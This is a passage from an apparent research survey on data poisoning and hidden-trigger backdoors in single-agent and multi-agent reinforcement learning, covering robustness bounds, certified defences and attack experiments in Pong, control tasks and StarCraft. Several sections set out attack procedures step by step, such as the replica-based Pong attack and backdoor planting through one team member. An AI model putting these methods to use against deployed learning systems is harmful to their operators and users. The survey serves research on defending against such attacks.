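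This learner needs to know ε, or a close upper limit on it, to decide how pessimistic to be. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. Their argument uses a dataset with two actions. Action 1 has 1% of the records, all with a reward of 1, and action 2 has the other 99%, with an average reward of 0.5. If the data are clean, action 1 is better by 0.5. But an attacker who may alter 1% of the records could have produced the same dataset from one in which action 1 always had a reward of 0.

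A learner that always finds the best policy in clean data must choose action 1, so it loses 0.5 if the data are poisoned. A learner that assumes ε could be 1% can avoid this loss by choosing action 2, but then it loses 0.5 if the data are clean. An online learner could try action 1 more often, so that the attacker could no longer falsify all the results with the same allowance.

### Four agents and 625 joint actions

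Four agents with five actions each have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 records of one state, or 16 per joint action on average. If the records are spread evenly, an attacker who can alter 1% of them, or 100 records, can rewrite every record of six joint actions. The learner then has no accurate record of what those six joint actions do, and can't work out their effects without other assumptions about the game.

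A single agent with five actions would have 2,000 records of each. If the same 100 alterations all fell on one action, they would affect 5% of its records and, with rewards between 0 and 1, could shift its average reward by at most 0.05.

The attacker targeting the group may need fewer than 100 alterations. Raising all four agents' rewards for one joint action to the maximum takes 16. No agent then appears to gain by deviating from that joint action, so the data contain a false Nash equilibrium. The attacker can also make a real equilibrium look unstable by rewriting the 16 records of one deviation from it, unless the equilibrium already gives the maximum reward. Making an action dominant would take many more changes.

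A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can still alter 1% of the records. With a million records there are 1,600 per joint action, so 10,000 alterations are still enough to change every record of six joint actions. A larger dataset does help if the attacker can alter only a fixed number of records, because 100 alterations would cover only a sixteenth of the records of one joint action.

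The group would be easier to protect if its reward were the sum of four contributions, each depending on one agent's action. The learner would then need to estimate 20 contributions instead of 625 rewards. Each action of each agent appears in about 2,000 records, so altering 100 of them would again corrupt only 5%. But this works only if the reward is such a sum. In the earlier pallet game, lifting beats fetching parcels only if the partner lifts too, and no sum of separate contributions can express that.

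Two other papers relax the assumption of a small linear model. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single learner can find a nearly optimal policy even when there are more features than samples, as long as only a few of the features matter. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) extends the guarantees to more general formulas by giving less weight to records about which the learner is uncertain. It measures the total amount of corruption instead of the share of altered records, and the learner has to know that total.

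### Two-player zero-sum games

With two players, the learner has to find an equilibrium from corrupted data, which requires more coverage. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) measure the loss by how much each player could gain by responding optimally to the other's learned policy, added up over both players. This gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order Hdε. In the tabular case, d is now the number of pairs of a state and a joint action.

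A single learner needs data that cover the best policy. In a two-player game, the data must cover the equilibrium and every deviation from it by one player, because otherwise the learner can't check that neither player would gain by deviating. The attack that fakes a zero-sum equilibrium has a similar condition, except that the data must cover the attacker's target and the deviations from it.

The learner works backwards from the last step and keeps two robust estimates of the game, one pessimistic for each player. It solves both games and takes each player's policy from the estimate that is pessimistic for that player. The table gives the part of the bound on the gap that remains however many episodes the dataset holds. For a game with H = 10 and d = 10, the last column gives a rough estimate of the ε above which the bound exceeds 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The largest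 possible gap is about 10, so a bound above that guarantees nothing.

| Coverage | What the attacker may alter | Gap from corruption | Largest useful ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature, after the attack | Anything | H²dε | 1% |
| Equilibrium and deviations, after the attack | Rewards and next states | H²dε | 1% |
| Equilibrium and deviations, before the attack | Anything | H²d^(3/2)√ε | 0.001% |
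| Same, if no feature vector is close to zero | Anything | H²d³ε | 0.01% |

The last two rows describe the more realistic case, because an attacker who can alter anything may well destroy the records the learner needs most. Here the bounds guarantee nothing, even in this small game, unless the attacker alters fewer than one record in 10,000. They may be overly cautious, since they cover the worst possible attack on the worst possible game.

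Nika and colleagues show that without full coverage the learner must be given ε here too. If the second player has only one action, the game becomes a single-agent problem, so the single-agent impossibility result applies. With full coverage, the learner itself doesn't use ε, although some robust regression methods do.

### More players and human preferences

A later paper, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), allows any number of players and replaces recorded rewards with human judgements. Each record contains two episodes and one label per agent, which marks the better episode for that agent. The better episode is assumed to win the comparison more often when the difference in total reward is larger, with a 73% chance for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2. The attacker can alter a share ε of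 these records in any way, for example by reversing labels or changing what happened in an episode.

The learner first estimates each agent's rewards with a robust method that takes ε as an input, then looks for the joint policy with the smallest gap, now summed over all n agents. If the data cover every feature, the gap from corruption grows almost in proportion to nε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the gap grows with n√ε.

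The weaker coverage condition helps when there are many agents. In the game with 625 joint actions, a single agent can deviate from an equilibrium of fixed actions in 16 ways, so the learner needs records of only 17 joint actions, the equilibrium and those deviations. If all 10,000 records were spread evenly over these 17, each would have about 588 records. The attacker's 100 alterations could then corrupt 17% of one joint action's records, whereas with the records spread over all 625 they could corrupt every record of six joint actions. But nobody knows the equilibrium before collecting the data.

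The bounds are less mild than they look from the factor n, because they also contain d, which in a table grows exponentially with the number of agents. The problem of having 625 joint actions therefore remains, expressed in terms of features.

Both methods are also impractical to run because they examine every joint policy. With four agents, five actions each and ten states, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ joint policies even if the agents never choose at random. Nika and colleagues therefore consider a weaker goal, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws a joint action at random and no agent would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the coordinator and follow its own policy. The learner can find one much faster by simulating agents with low regret, and the gap still grows with √ε. But the agents need a shared source of randomness, and an agent that sees its own instruction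 might still prefer to disobey it.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) had already given guarantees for single agents that learn from corrupted preferences. Its learner estimates a range of plausible reward functions and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. Extending this to groups is difficult because each agent has its own range of plausible rewards, and a change in any agent's rewards may change the equilibrium.

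### Training on separate parts and voting

The bounds so far describe how losses grow, but rarely show how much tampering a particular policy could withstand. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates this amount for a single agent. It splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate policy on each part and chooses every action by a vote among these policies.

COPA assigns each episode to a part using a fixed rule that depends only on that episode's contents. Adding or removing one episode therefore changes only one part, and so only one vote. If the rule dealt out episodes in order instead, removing one could move all the later ones into different parts. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, one removal and one addition.

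Suppose 50 policies vote, 35 for braking and 15 for driving on. Each altered policy can switch from braking to driving on, which reduces the lead of 20 votes by 2. After nine changes, braking still wins by 26 votes to 24. After ten, the vote is tied. In general, K changes can't alter the decision if the lead is larger than 2K. Undoing K changes also shifts the lead by at most 2K, so a defender can apply the same argument to a dataset that may already be poisoned. If the lead there is larger than 2K and the attacker made at most K changes, the clean dataset would have led to the same action.

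This certificate guarantees that an action is unchanged, but not that it is good. COPA therefore also calculates a lower bound on the total reward. Starting from the first state, it finds the actions an attacker could cause with K changes, follows each one to the next state, and repeats until the end of the episode. The lowest total reward it finds is the guaranteed minimum. The method requires discrete actions and a deterministic environment, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

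The winning action's lead is much smaller in some states than in others. In Pong, for instance, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the point. Wu, Li and colleagues tried to increase these leads by adding up votes over several recent states. This helped in Freeway, where the right action usually stays the same for a while, but often weakened the certificates in Breakout and in a driving simulation.

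More parts generally make the vote harder to overturn, but each policy then learns from less data. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured the resulting drop in scores on clean data with 50 parts. With one common learning algorithm, COPA averaged 16.4 in Freeway and 325.7 in Breakout, while their own method without protective noise averaged 20.1 and 385.4.

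Fewer parts may be enough. COPA's rule assumes that a single altered episode can completely change the policy trained on its part. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses detailed knowledge of how each voter learns, and finds that in some cases 10 parts give stronger guarantees than 1,000. This result is for classifiers with poisoned training labels, and it may not carry over to reinforcement learners, whose errors can also lead them to new states.

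### Limiting the influence of each record

Liu and colleagues don't need separate parts because they add random noise to the training updates. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing results that reveal little about any single record. If no single record has much influence on the trained policy, a few false records can't do much harm.

Let J be the average total reward after training on clean data, b the largest possible total reward, and η (eta) a measure of how much the permitted number of alterations can influence training. One version of the guarantee is

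reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−η) × (J − bδ)

where δ is a small allowance for unlikely outcomes. If η is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the poisoned policy keeps at least 61% of the clean reward on average. More noise lowers η, and a larger number of alterations raises it. The formula also applies to random environments and continuous actions, which COPA's guarantee on total reward doesn't cover.

For Freeway, Liu and colleagues report that the guaranteed reward would still be at least half of the clean reward if an attacker altered 7.17% of the episodes, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This comparison exaggerates the difference because COPA certifies particular sequences of play, which in Freeway cover only the first 400 of 2,000 steps, while the noise method certifies an average over whole games. COPA's figure also probably comes from a different dataset, since 0.008% of the 976 episodes in Liu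 and colleagues' Freeway dataset would be less than one episode.

A fairer comparison is how many altered episodes a single decision can withstand. The table shows this for policies that were trained with the same learning algorithm and score similarly on clean data.

| Game | Method | Score on clean data | Altered episodes withstood, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
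| Freeway | Noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The noise method is much better in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout. More noise increases the protection but lowers performance. At the highest noise level in Breakout, decisions withstood 16.9 altered episodes on average, but the score on clean data fell to 268.4, and with another learning algorithm it fell from 389.3 to 102.7.

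All of these tests used a single agent. COPA's counting argument would also work for a centrally controlled team if each policy voted on joint actions, because one altered episode would change only one part of the data. But each policy would have little data to learn from. Splitting the 10,000 records of the four-agent example into 50 parts would leave 200 in each, so every policy would lack records of at least 425 of the 625 joint actions. The noise method could train on the whole dataset, but it would have to hide the influence of each record while still learning from the 16 records available for each joint action.

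## Experiments with false observations and rewards

Most of the proofs so far concern learners that keep small tables or fit simple formulas. Many of these results do not cover learners that use neural networks, so researchers have tested attacks on these learners in simulated games. The early experiments attacked a single agent, and later work on teams borrowed their methods.

### A Pong player that learns to lose

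Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values directly from images, while it was learning to play Pong. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continued. Each observation was four consecutive 80-by-80-pixel frames, or 25,600 brightness values.

The attacker could slightly change these values before the learner saw them, but couldn't touch the score or the network. The attacker also knew the reward function and roughly how often the learner updated its target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for a while to keep training stable. DQN draws random records from a replay buffer and moves its estimates towards

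y = r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

where Q̂ is the target network and s′ is the next state in the record. The attack enters through s′.

Before the victim starts training, the attacker trains another DQN on the negative of the score, which produces a policy that loses on purpose. The attacker also sets up a replica of the victim, which trains on the same records. At every step, the attacker then does the following:

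1. Intercept the next screen and look up what the losing policy would do there, say "down".
2. Compute a small change to the pixels that makes the replica rate "down" highest.
3. Pass the altered screen to the victim, which stores it as s′ and also uses it to choose its next action.

The replica is useful because changes that mislead one network often mislead another. When Behzadan and Munir trained two networks on the same records, more than 70% of the changes computed for one also misled the other.

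A false screen can distort the learning target even when the recorded reward is accurate. Suppose, using invented values, that the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the target network gives "up" a value of 0.6 and "down" a value of 0.2 on the true screen. The target is 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. On the altered screen, the network gives "up" 0.1 and "down" 0.3, so the target for the learner's previous move drops by half, to 0.297. The learner then moves down and may miss the ball, which adds a badly played point to its experience.

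The learner still receives accurate rewards, which work against the attack. If moving down loses the game, the learner receives −1 and lowers its estimate for "down" on that altered screen. The attacker therefore has to keep updating the replica and computing new changes.

Without an attack, the DQN took about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win 51% of its games, and after two weeks it won more than 80%. Under attack, its score quickly fell below that of the unattacked run and it kept losing. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which describes the same experiment, reports that the two runs diverged after 12 epochs, but doesn't convert epochs into steps or hours. Neither paper states how many times the researchers repeated the experiment.

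These scores come from games in which the attacker was still altering the screen, so they don't separate the effect of poisoned training from the effect of false screens during play. Even a well-trained policy might lose if someone altered every screen it saw. To measure the damage to the policy itself, the researchers would have had to stop the training, restore the true screen and let the DQN play again. The DQN probably did learn a bad policy, since it trained from scratch on false screens throughout, but the experiment doesn't measure how bad it was.

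The attacker also altered the screen at every step, whereas the learners in Behzadan and Munir's survey recovered from less frequent changes.

In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) defended the learner by adding random noise to its parameters during training. They report that images altered to fool one network were then less likely to fool another, which weakens any attack that relies on a replica of the learner's network.

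### Choosing which updates to corrupt

An attacker who can't interfere at every step has to choose when to interfere. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, studied this choice for policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. These learners collect a batch of experience, use it to update their policy, then discard it and collect a new one.

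The attacker can corrupt at most C of the K batches, and can change the states, actions or rewards in each by only a limited amount. In one setting of a simple balancing task, for instance, the attacker can flip up to 10% of the actions in a batch. The attacker reads the learner's records but doesn't know the environment's rules and can't experiment in it.

For each batch, the attacker simulates two updates, one with the accurate records and one with the most damaging changes it can find. The further apart the two resulting policies are, the more vulnerable the learner is at that moment. After k batches, c of them corrupted, the attacker corrupts the next one only if this distance is at or above the following quantile of the distances so far:

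1 − (C − c) / (K − k)

Suppose the attacker may corrupt 300 of 1,000 batches and has corrupted 100 of the first 400. It may then corrupt 200 of the remaining 600, so it corrupts a batch only if the batch's distance is in the top third.

To find damaging changes, the attacker uses the true records to estimate how much reward normally follows from each state. It then alters the batch so that the update favours actions that earn less than the estimate. The attacker plans only one update ahead because the learner hasn't yet produced the later batches.

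Sun and colleagues also prove that a small change in the policy can cause only limited damage. If a corrupted batch shifts the policy's action probabilities by at most δ in any state, the loss of expected total reward is at most

4δ²γA / (1 − γ)² + 2δA / (1 − γ)

in a slightly simplified form of their bound. A is the largest amount by which a single action can raise or lower the expected total reward, compared with what the policy would normally do. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 6A. Even a shift of one percentage point can therefore cost several times as much as a single bad action, because it applies in every state the agent visits.

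Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four policy-gradient algorithms in five simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a one-legged robot hop. They averaged each result over 10 runs. One of the algorithms was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still uses to retrain policies.

The researchers compared their attack with two others that picked batches at random. The first changed the rewards in a random direction. The second used the same method as the full attack to find damaging changes, so comparing it with the full attack isolates the effect of timing.

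Well-chosen changes reduced the learner's reward more than random ones did, and choosing which batches to corrupt reduced it further in almost all cases. Random corruption often did little and sometimes helped the learner. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the environment. An action with a low immediate reward may lead to a better state later, so an attacker who makes it look attractive can accidentally improve the policy. The paper shows the losses in reward only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of batches contributed.

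This experiment is better evidence of poisoning than the Pong attack because, in the main procedure, the agent acts on accurate observations and the attacker alters the records only afterwards, before the update. A drop in reward therefore reflects a worse policy. But because the learner discards each batch after using it, later accurate batches can repair the damage, as they did for the exploring agent that had received seven false rewards.

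In the main tests, the attacker knew the learner's algorithm and parameters. An attacker that knew only the algorithm had to train an imitation of the learner, and its attack was weaker but still worked. In one test, an attacker that could switch between altering states, actions and rewards did significantly better than attackers that could alter only one of the three.

Sun and colleagues also tried to teach learners a target policy of always going right in the pole-balancing and landing tasks. Their attack succeeded with all three kinds of tampering. A version of Behzadan and Munir's attack mostly failed, even when allowed much larger changes. That attack alters each state just enough to make the target action the most likely one, which is enough for a DQN that takes its highest-valued action. A policy-gradient learner samples its actions according to their probabilities, so if the target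 action has a probability of 51%, the learner still does something else 49% of the time.

In an additional test, the attack also significantly reduced the reward of soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old records. The attacker corrupted every update, however, so the test doesn't show whether choosing when to attack would save effort. Sun and colleagues say that poisoning is still challenging in practice because of the computation it takes and the uncertainty of the environment.

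### Reaching a team through one member

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues' *One4All* applied poisoning to cooperative teams. According to Yu and colleagues, its two techniques, SNPA and TAPA, covertly poison the whole team by manipulating one agent's observations or reward function.

In value decomposition methods such as VDN, false observations given to one agent can mislead another. In an invented example, robots A and B share a reward of 10 if A turns the way a sign tells it to and B waits. After training, each values its correct action at 5, so the team value is 10. An attacker then swaps the sign in A's camera image. B still waits, but A turns the wrong way and the team receives 0, which is 10 less than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, VDN lowers both agents' values by 1, to 4, even though B acted correctly.

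If this happens again, the team expects 8 and receives 0, and both values fall by another 0.8, to 3.2. If B values driving on at 3.5, it now stops waiting. Two false images in A's camera have changed B's policy, even though B saw and did everything correctly.

An attacker can't tamper with the reward for A alone if the team learns from a single shared number, so this attack needs a system in which A keeps its own copy of the reward or learns from a separate one. How quickly the error spreads then depends on how much A's new behaviour affects what its teammates experience, as in the pallet example.

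### False beliefs in a trading game

Some cooperative methods give an attacker other things to falsify besides observations and rewards. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021), a preliminary draft, discusses three such methods but reports an experiment on only one.

That method uses public beliefs, which are the probabilities that everyone in the team assigns to each agent's private information after seeing its public actions. Fujimoto and Pedersen tested it in a game in which two players each receive one of 12 items in secret. Each player then says one of 12 words, and finally each privately requests a trade. Both get a reward of 1 if each asks to swap its own item for the one the other holds. If the words carried no information, each player would have to guess the other's item, and both would guess right in an average of one game in 144.

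Before anyone speaks, the public belief gives each item a probability of 1/12. If the first player says a word that it uses for only two items, the probability rises to 1/2 for each of those and falls to 0 for the rest. The players learn to choose words and trades based on this belief.

Fujimoto and Pedersen gave the attacker full access to the learners' parameters and had it alter the beliefs during training. It used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. They tried amounts of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with five runs for each group. Without an attack, close to 100% of the runs had reached the best policy after 1,000 episodes, halfway through training. The attacked groups reached it significantly less often and didn't converge to it. Their average reward fell as the changes got larger.

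These changes are very large for probabilities. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.083 gives a negative number, and adding 0.3 to all 12 probabilities makes them add up to 4.6 instead of 1. Unless the attacker corrected the altered beliefs, a simple validity check would expose the attack. The draft also doesn't specify whether the researchers evaluated the players with accurate beliefs, so it is unclear how much of the loss would remain after the attack.

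The attack on mean-field methods is only a proposal. These methods simplify learning in large groups by giving each agent its own observation and the average of everyone's observations. Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that many small changes could shift this average and harm training. If an attacker changed the observations of 100 robots by 0.02 each in random directions, the changes would mostly cancel and the average would typically move by about 0.002. If the changes all pointed the same way, the average would move by 0.02, although no single robot's data would look more suspicious. The attacker could also alter the average of the agents' actions to make the group look less predictable.

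The remaining proposal concerns social dilemmas such as the warehouse crossing, where each robot gains by pushing on but both do better if both yield. The attacker would train its own agent to make small changes to a victim's policy, rewarding the agent whenever the victim failed to cooperate. The agent would change the policy network directly rather than through false training records. The draft doesn't specify whether this would happen during or after training, so the proposal may not be an example of policy poisoning.

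### A ride-sharing fleet

In *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2025) studied false rewards in cooperative teams, including one that dispatches shared taxis. Their attacker changes a share ε of the rewards during training but can't access the policies or other agents' observations.

Choi and colleagues report that the taxis learned to favour unprofitable areas, and that checks on individual trips did not reveal this. They could not distinguish the damage from ordinary variation in training when ε was below a certain value. Above that value, the policy visibly collapsed. They also report that larger teams were easier to attack because a shared value function spreads each false reward over more updates.

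This is a short late-breaking conference report, and its summary gives no rewards, values of ε or numbers of runs. The claims are plausible, but they can't show how vulnerable a dispatch system is. The threshold may depend on the number of runs. Suppose the average reward varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10. With five clean and five poisoned runs, the true difference would have to be roughly 20 to give an 80% chance of detecting the damage at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 of each, a difference of about 6 would be enough. A level of poisoning that looks harmless in a small experiment may therefore be clearly visible in a larger one, and a company that trains a single policy has even less to compare.

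Other recent experiments on teams have focused on hidden triggers. In *BLAST*, for example, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) attack a whole team through a backdoor in a single agent.

### The results together

The table lists the experiments for which the published accounts describe both the tampering and its effect.

| Study | Victim | What the attacker altered | How much | Clean result | Poisoned result | Runs |
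|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | One DQN playing Pong | Observations | Small pixel changes at every step | 51% wins after about 16 hours | Score soon below the clean run, continued losing | Not stated |
| Sun and colleagues | Single policy-gradient learners in five control tasks | States, actions or rewards | Limited changes to a limited number of batches | Reward curves only | Lower reward, in almost all cases lower than with random timing | 10 per result |
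| Fujimoto and Pedersen | Two cooperating players in a trading game | Public beliefs | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 per value | Close to 100% of runs at the best policy after 1,000 episodes | Significantly fewer runs at the best policy | 5 per group |
| Choi and colleagues | Cooperative teams, including a taxi fleet | Rewards | A share ε of them | No figure | Preference for unprofitable areas | Not stated |

The experiments show that poisoning is possible in simulation, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. If an attack worked in all five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it worked in all ten of ten runs, the limit is 26%. Repeated runs also measure only the effect of chance in training, so they don't show whether the attack would work in other games or against other learners.

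The attackers also had a lot of access. In the Pong experiment, the attacker intercepted every image and computed a change to it before the learner saw it. Sun and colleagues' attacker read every batch and simulated the learner's next update, usually with the learner's own parameters. In the trading game, the attacker could write directly to an internal variable. In a real system, someone with this much access might have simpler ways to do harm, such as replacing the policy.

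The victims in these experiments also had no special protection. Choi and colleagues list reward estimates that resist corruption as future work. A defence that works against one attack may not help much against others. Standen and colleagues report that retraining a reinforcement learner on examples of an attack protects it only against that attack.

### Agreement with the theory

Sun and colleagues' results agree with the theory on one general point, that the choice of changes matters more than their number. In the proofs, an attacker who knows the environment can teach a target policy by changing only selected rewards or transitions. The experiments show that well-chosen changes also work better than random ones against neural networks, even when the attacker doesn't know the environment.

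The experiments do not test whether an attacker can intervene less often as training continues. Liu and Lai prove that the mixed attack can do so when low-regret learners settle on the target. But Behzadan and Munir's attacker intervened at every step, and Sun and colleagues fixed the number of corrupted batches in advance. To test the prediction on neural networks, an experiment would have to let the attacker intervene only when the agents depart from the target, and count the interventions over time. The prediction might not hold for neural networks, because they generally have no guarantee of low regret.

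The closest theoretical result on false observations is Lu and colleagues' proof that a learner can adapt to a disguise that stays the same throughout training. The proof doesn't cover the Pong attack, where the attacker computed a new change for each screen as the learner developed. The same true screen could therefore look slightly different each time.

The theory has been tested least on groups of agents. Wu and colleagues show how false rewards in a stored dataset can make each agent's target action dominant, but the team experiments here measure lost reward, which doesn't show whether the agents have reached an equilibrium. In the pallet example, two robots earn 8 in total if they lift together and 6 if they both fetch parcels. A drop from 8 to 6 after an attack could mean both robots have settled into the parcels equilibrium. But they could also average 6 by lifting together some of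 the time and failing to coordinate the rest.

Robots that haven't settled on a policy may improve with further training on accurate data, while robots that have settled on both fetching parcels may keep doing so until someone retrains them together. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by stopping the attack, holding all but one robot's policy fixed, and checking whether the remaining robot can get more reward by changing its own.

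Choi and colleagues claim that larger teams are easier to attack, and in Nika and colleagues' bounds the possible loss also grows with the number of agents. However, the bounds add up what each agent could gain by deviating after learning from a corrupted dataset of human preferences, while Choi and colleagues' taxi study concerns the performance of a team with a shared reward. Wu and colleagues' worst case suggests the opposite, because the changes needed to make every target action dominant grow exponentially with the number of agents. Whether a larger team is easier to poison may therefore depend on whether the attacker wants any bad outcome or a particular one. Running both kinds of attack on the same task with teams of different sizes could test this.

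## Experiments with hidden triggers and their removal

General poisoning lowers a team's performance, so a defender can at least look for a drop. A backdoor may cause almost no drop until the trigger appears. In one experiment with BLAST, an attack by Fang and colleagues that compromises a whole team through a single agent, the backdoored team won 93.7% of its StarCraft battles without the trigger and 3.1% with it. The clean team won 95.6%. A tester would need about 2,200 battles from each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 93.7% and 95.6% at the usual 5% significance level, and someone who buys a trained team usually has no clean version to compare it with.

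### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The attacker chooses a trigger that an agent can observe, such as a patch on an image or another agent's movements. In some training episodes, the attacker inserts the trigger and alters the rewards or actions so that the agent learns to behave harmfully when the trigger appears. The other episodes are clean and teach the agent its normal task.

The result has to meet two conditions at once. Yu and colleagues write them as

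π_b(x) ≈ π_c(x) and π_b(f(x)) ≈ π_t(f(x))

Here π_b is the backdoored policy, π_c is a clean policy, and π_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. The observation x contains no trigger, and f(x) is x with the trigger added.

The poisoning rate is the share of episodes that are poisoned. When Fang and colleagues raised it from 2% to 20%, the trigger became more effective, but the team also played worse when the trigger was absent.

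This kind of attacker usually needs more access than one who edits a few rewards. In most of the experiments below, the attacker trains or retrains the policy, as a contractor might, and the defender receives only the finished policy.

### An opponent's behaviour as the trigger

Early backdoors in reinforcement learning required the attacker to alter the victim's observations directly, for example by adding a patch to a game screen. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) instead used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger: the opponent briefly stood still. The victims played two-player games between simulated bodies, including the runner-and-blocker contest that Gleave and colleagues had studied.

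The researchers first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible. They then recorded games in which the victim played normally against an ordinary opponent but switched to the losing policy once the opponent showed the trigger. Finally, they trained a single network to imitate the victim in these games. The network had a memory, so it could keep losing after the opponent started moving again. Because this memory fades, the victim had to lose quickly. The losing policy took 12% to 51% fewer steps to lose than standing still did.

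The table gives the victim's win rates. The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning the backdoored network on 1,000 normal games.

| Game | Clean agent | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | With trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged bodies | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Race, humanoids | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Runner and blocker | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
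| Sumo, humanoids | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

The backdoor was well hidden in three games, but the sumo wrestler was noticeably weaker even without the trigger. A lower win rate didn't always mean more defeats. In the humanoid race, 69.3% of triggered games ended in a tie, and the victim lost 20.8%, compared with 52.2% of games without the trigger.

Fine-tuning helped in three games but didn't remove the backdoor, and much longer fine-tuning changed the win rates by only about 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the trigger seldom appears in normal games, so fine-tuning does little to change the network's response to it.

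### From a whole team to one member

In 2022, Chen, Zheng and Gong's *MARNet* extended backdoor attacks to cooperative teams. According to Fang and colleagues, it plants the backdoor in every agent and alters the team reward to encourage the agents' worst actions, which they take as soon as the trigger appears. In later tests by Yu and colleagues, the trigger was a particular texture. A team trained with QMIX won 99.1% of its games without the trigger and 21.9% with it. For COMA, another algorithm for cooperative teams, the win rate fell from 95.1% to 35.7%.

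Altering every agent requires a lot of access, and an immediate reaction to a fixed pattern is relatively easy to detect. One4All, which uses distance as its trigger, had already shown that a backdoor in one agent could be enough. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) also altered only one agent, but spread the trigger over time and space. Their trigger is a short series of ordinary moves by an enemy unit near the backdoored agent. Each observation looks normal on its own, but the agent's network has a memory, so it can respond to the whole sequence.

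The attacker starts with a trained team and retrains one agent while the others stay fixed. After the trigger, that agent receives the team's reward inverted, so it gets more when the team does worse, plus a bonus whenever a teammate's next action differs from what it would have been if the agent had behaved normally. To calculate this bonus, the attacker has to run each step twice and rewind the simulator in between, which would be impossible with real robots.

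BLAST replaces the reversed reward with a bonus for bringing teammates closer to the worst situations recorded in earlier games. In both studies, the backdoored soldier leaves the fight but stays where its teammates can see it. Some teammates move to worse positions, and the team stops concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time. The teammates die first, followed by the backdoored soldier.

The table shows the StarCraft results. Attack success is the relative fall in win rate from the clean team to the backdoored team with the trigger present. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams.

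| Study | Agents in the team | Algorithm | Poisoning rate | Clean team wins | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Yan and Liu | 8 | VDN | 5% | 95.6% | about 92% | about 8% | 91.6% |
| | 8 | QMIX | 5% | 96.8% | about 93% | about 9% | 90.7% |
| BLAST | 8 | VDN | 5% | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| | 8 | QMIX | 5% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
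| | 8 | MAPPO | 5% | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| | 3 | VDN | 5% | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| | 3 | QMIX | 5% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| | 3 | MAPPO | 5% | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| | 5 | VDN | 2% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| | 5 | QMIX | 2% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| | 5 | MAPPO | 2% | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

Fang and colleagues also tested BLAST with VDN and QMIX in a pursuit game, where eight agents try to surround ten evaders. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the team's reward fell when the trigger appeared and stayed near its normal level otherwise. The paper shows this result only as plotted curves.

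These results are strong, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from misleading the teammates. A team, especially one of three, would also win less often if one member stopped fighting, and neither study compares the attack with an idle teammate. The 2024 study does test the two parts of the reward separately. With VDN, attack success was 79.1% with the upside-down reward alone, 13.2% with only the bonus for changing teammates' actions, and 91.6% with both. Misleading the teammates therefore seems to make the attack more effective, though the backdoored agent can do most of the damage without being rewarded for misleading them. Neither study reports how much the results vary between training runs.

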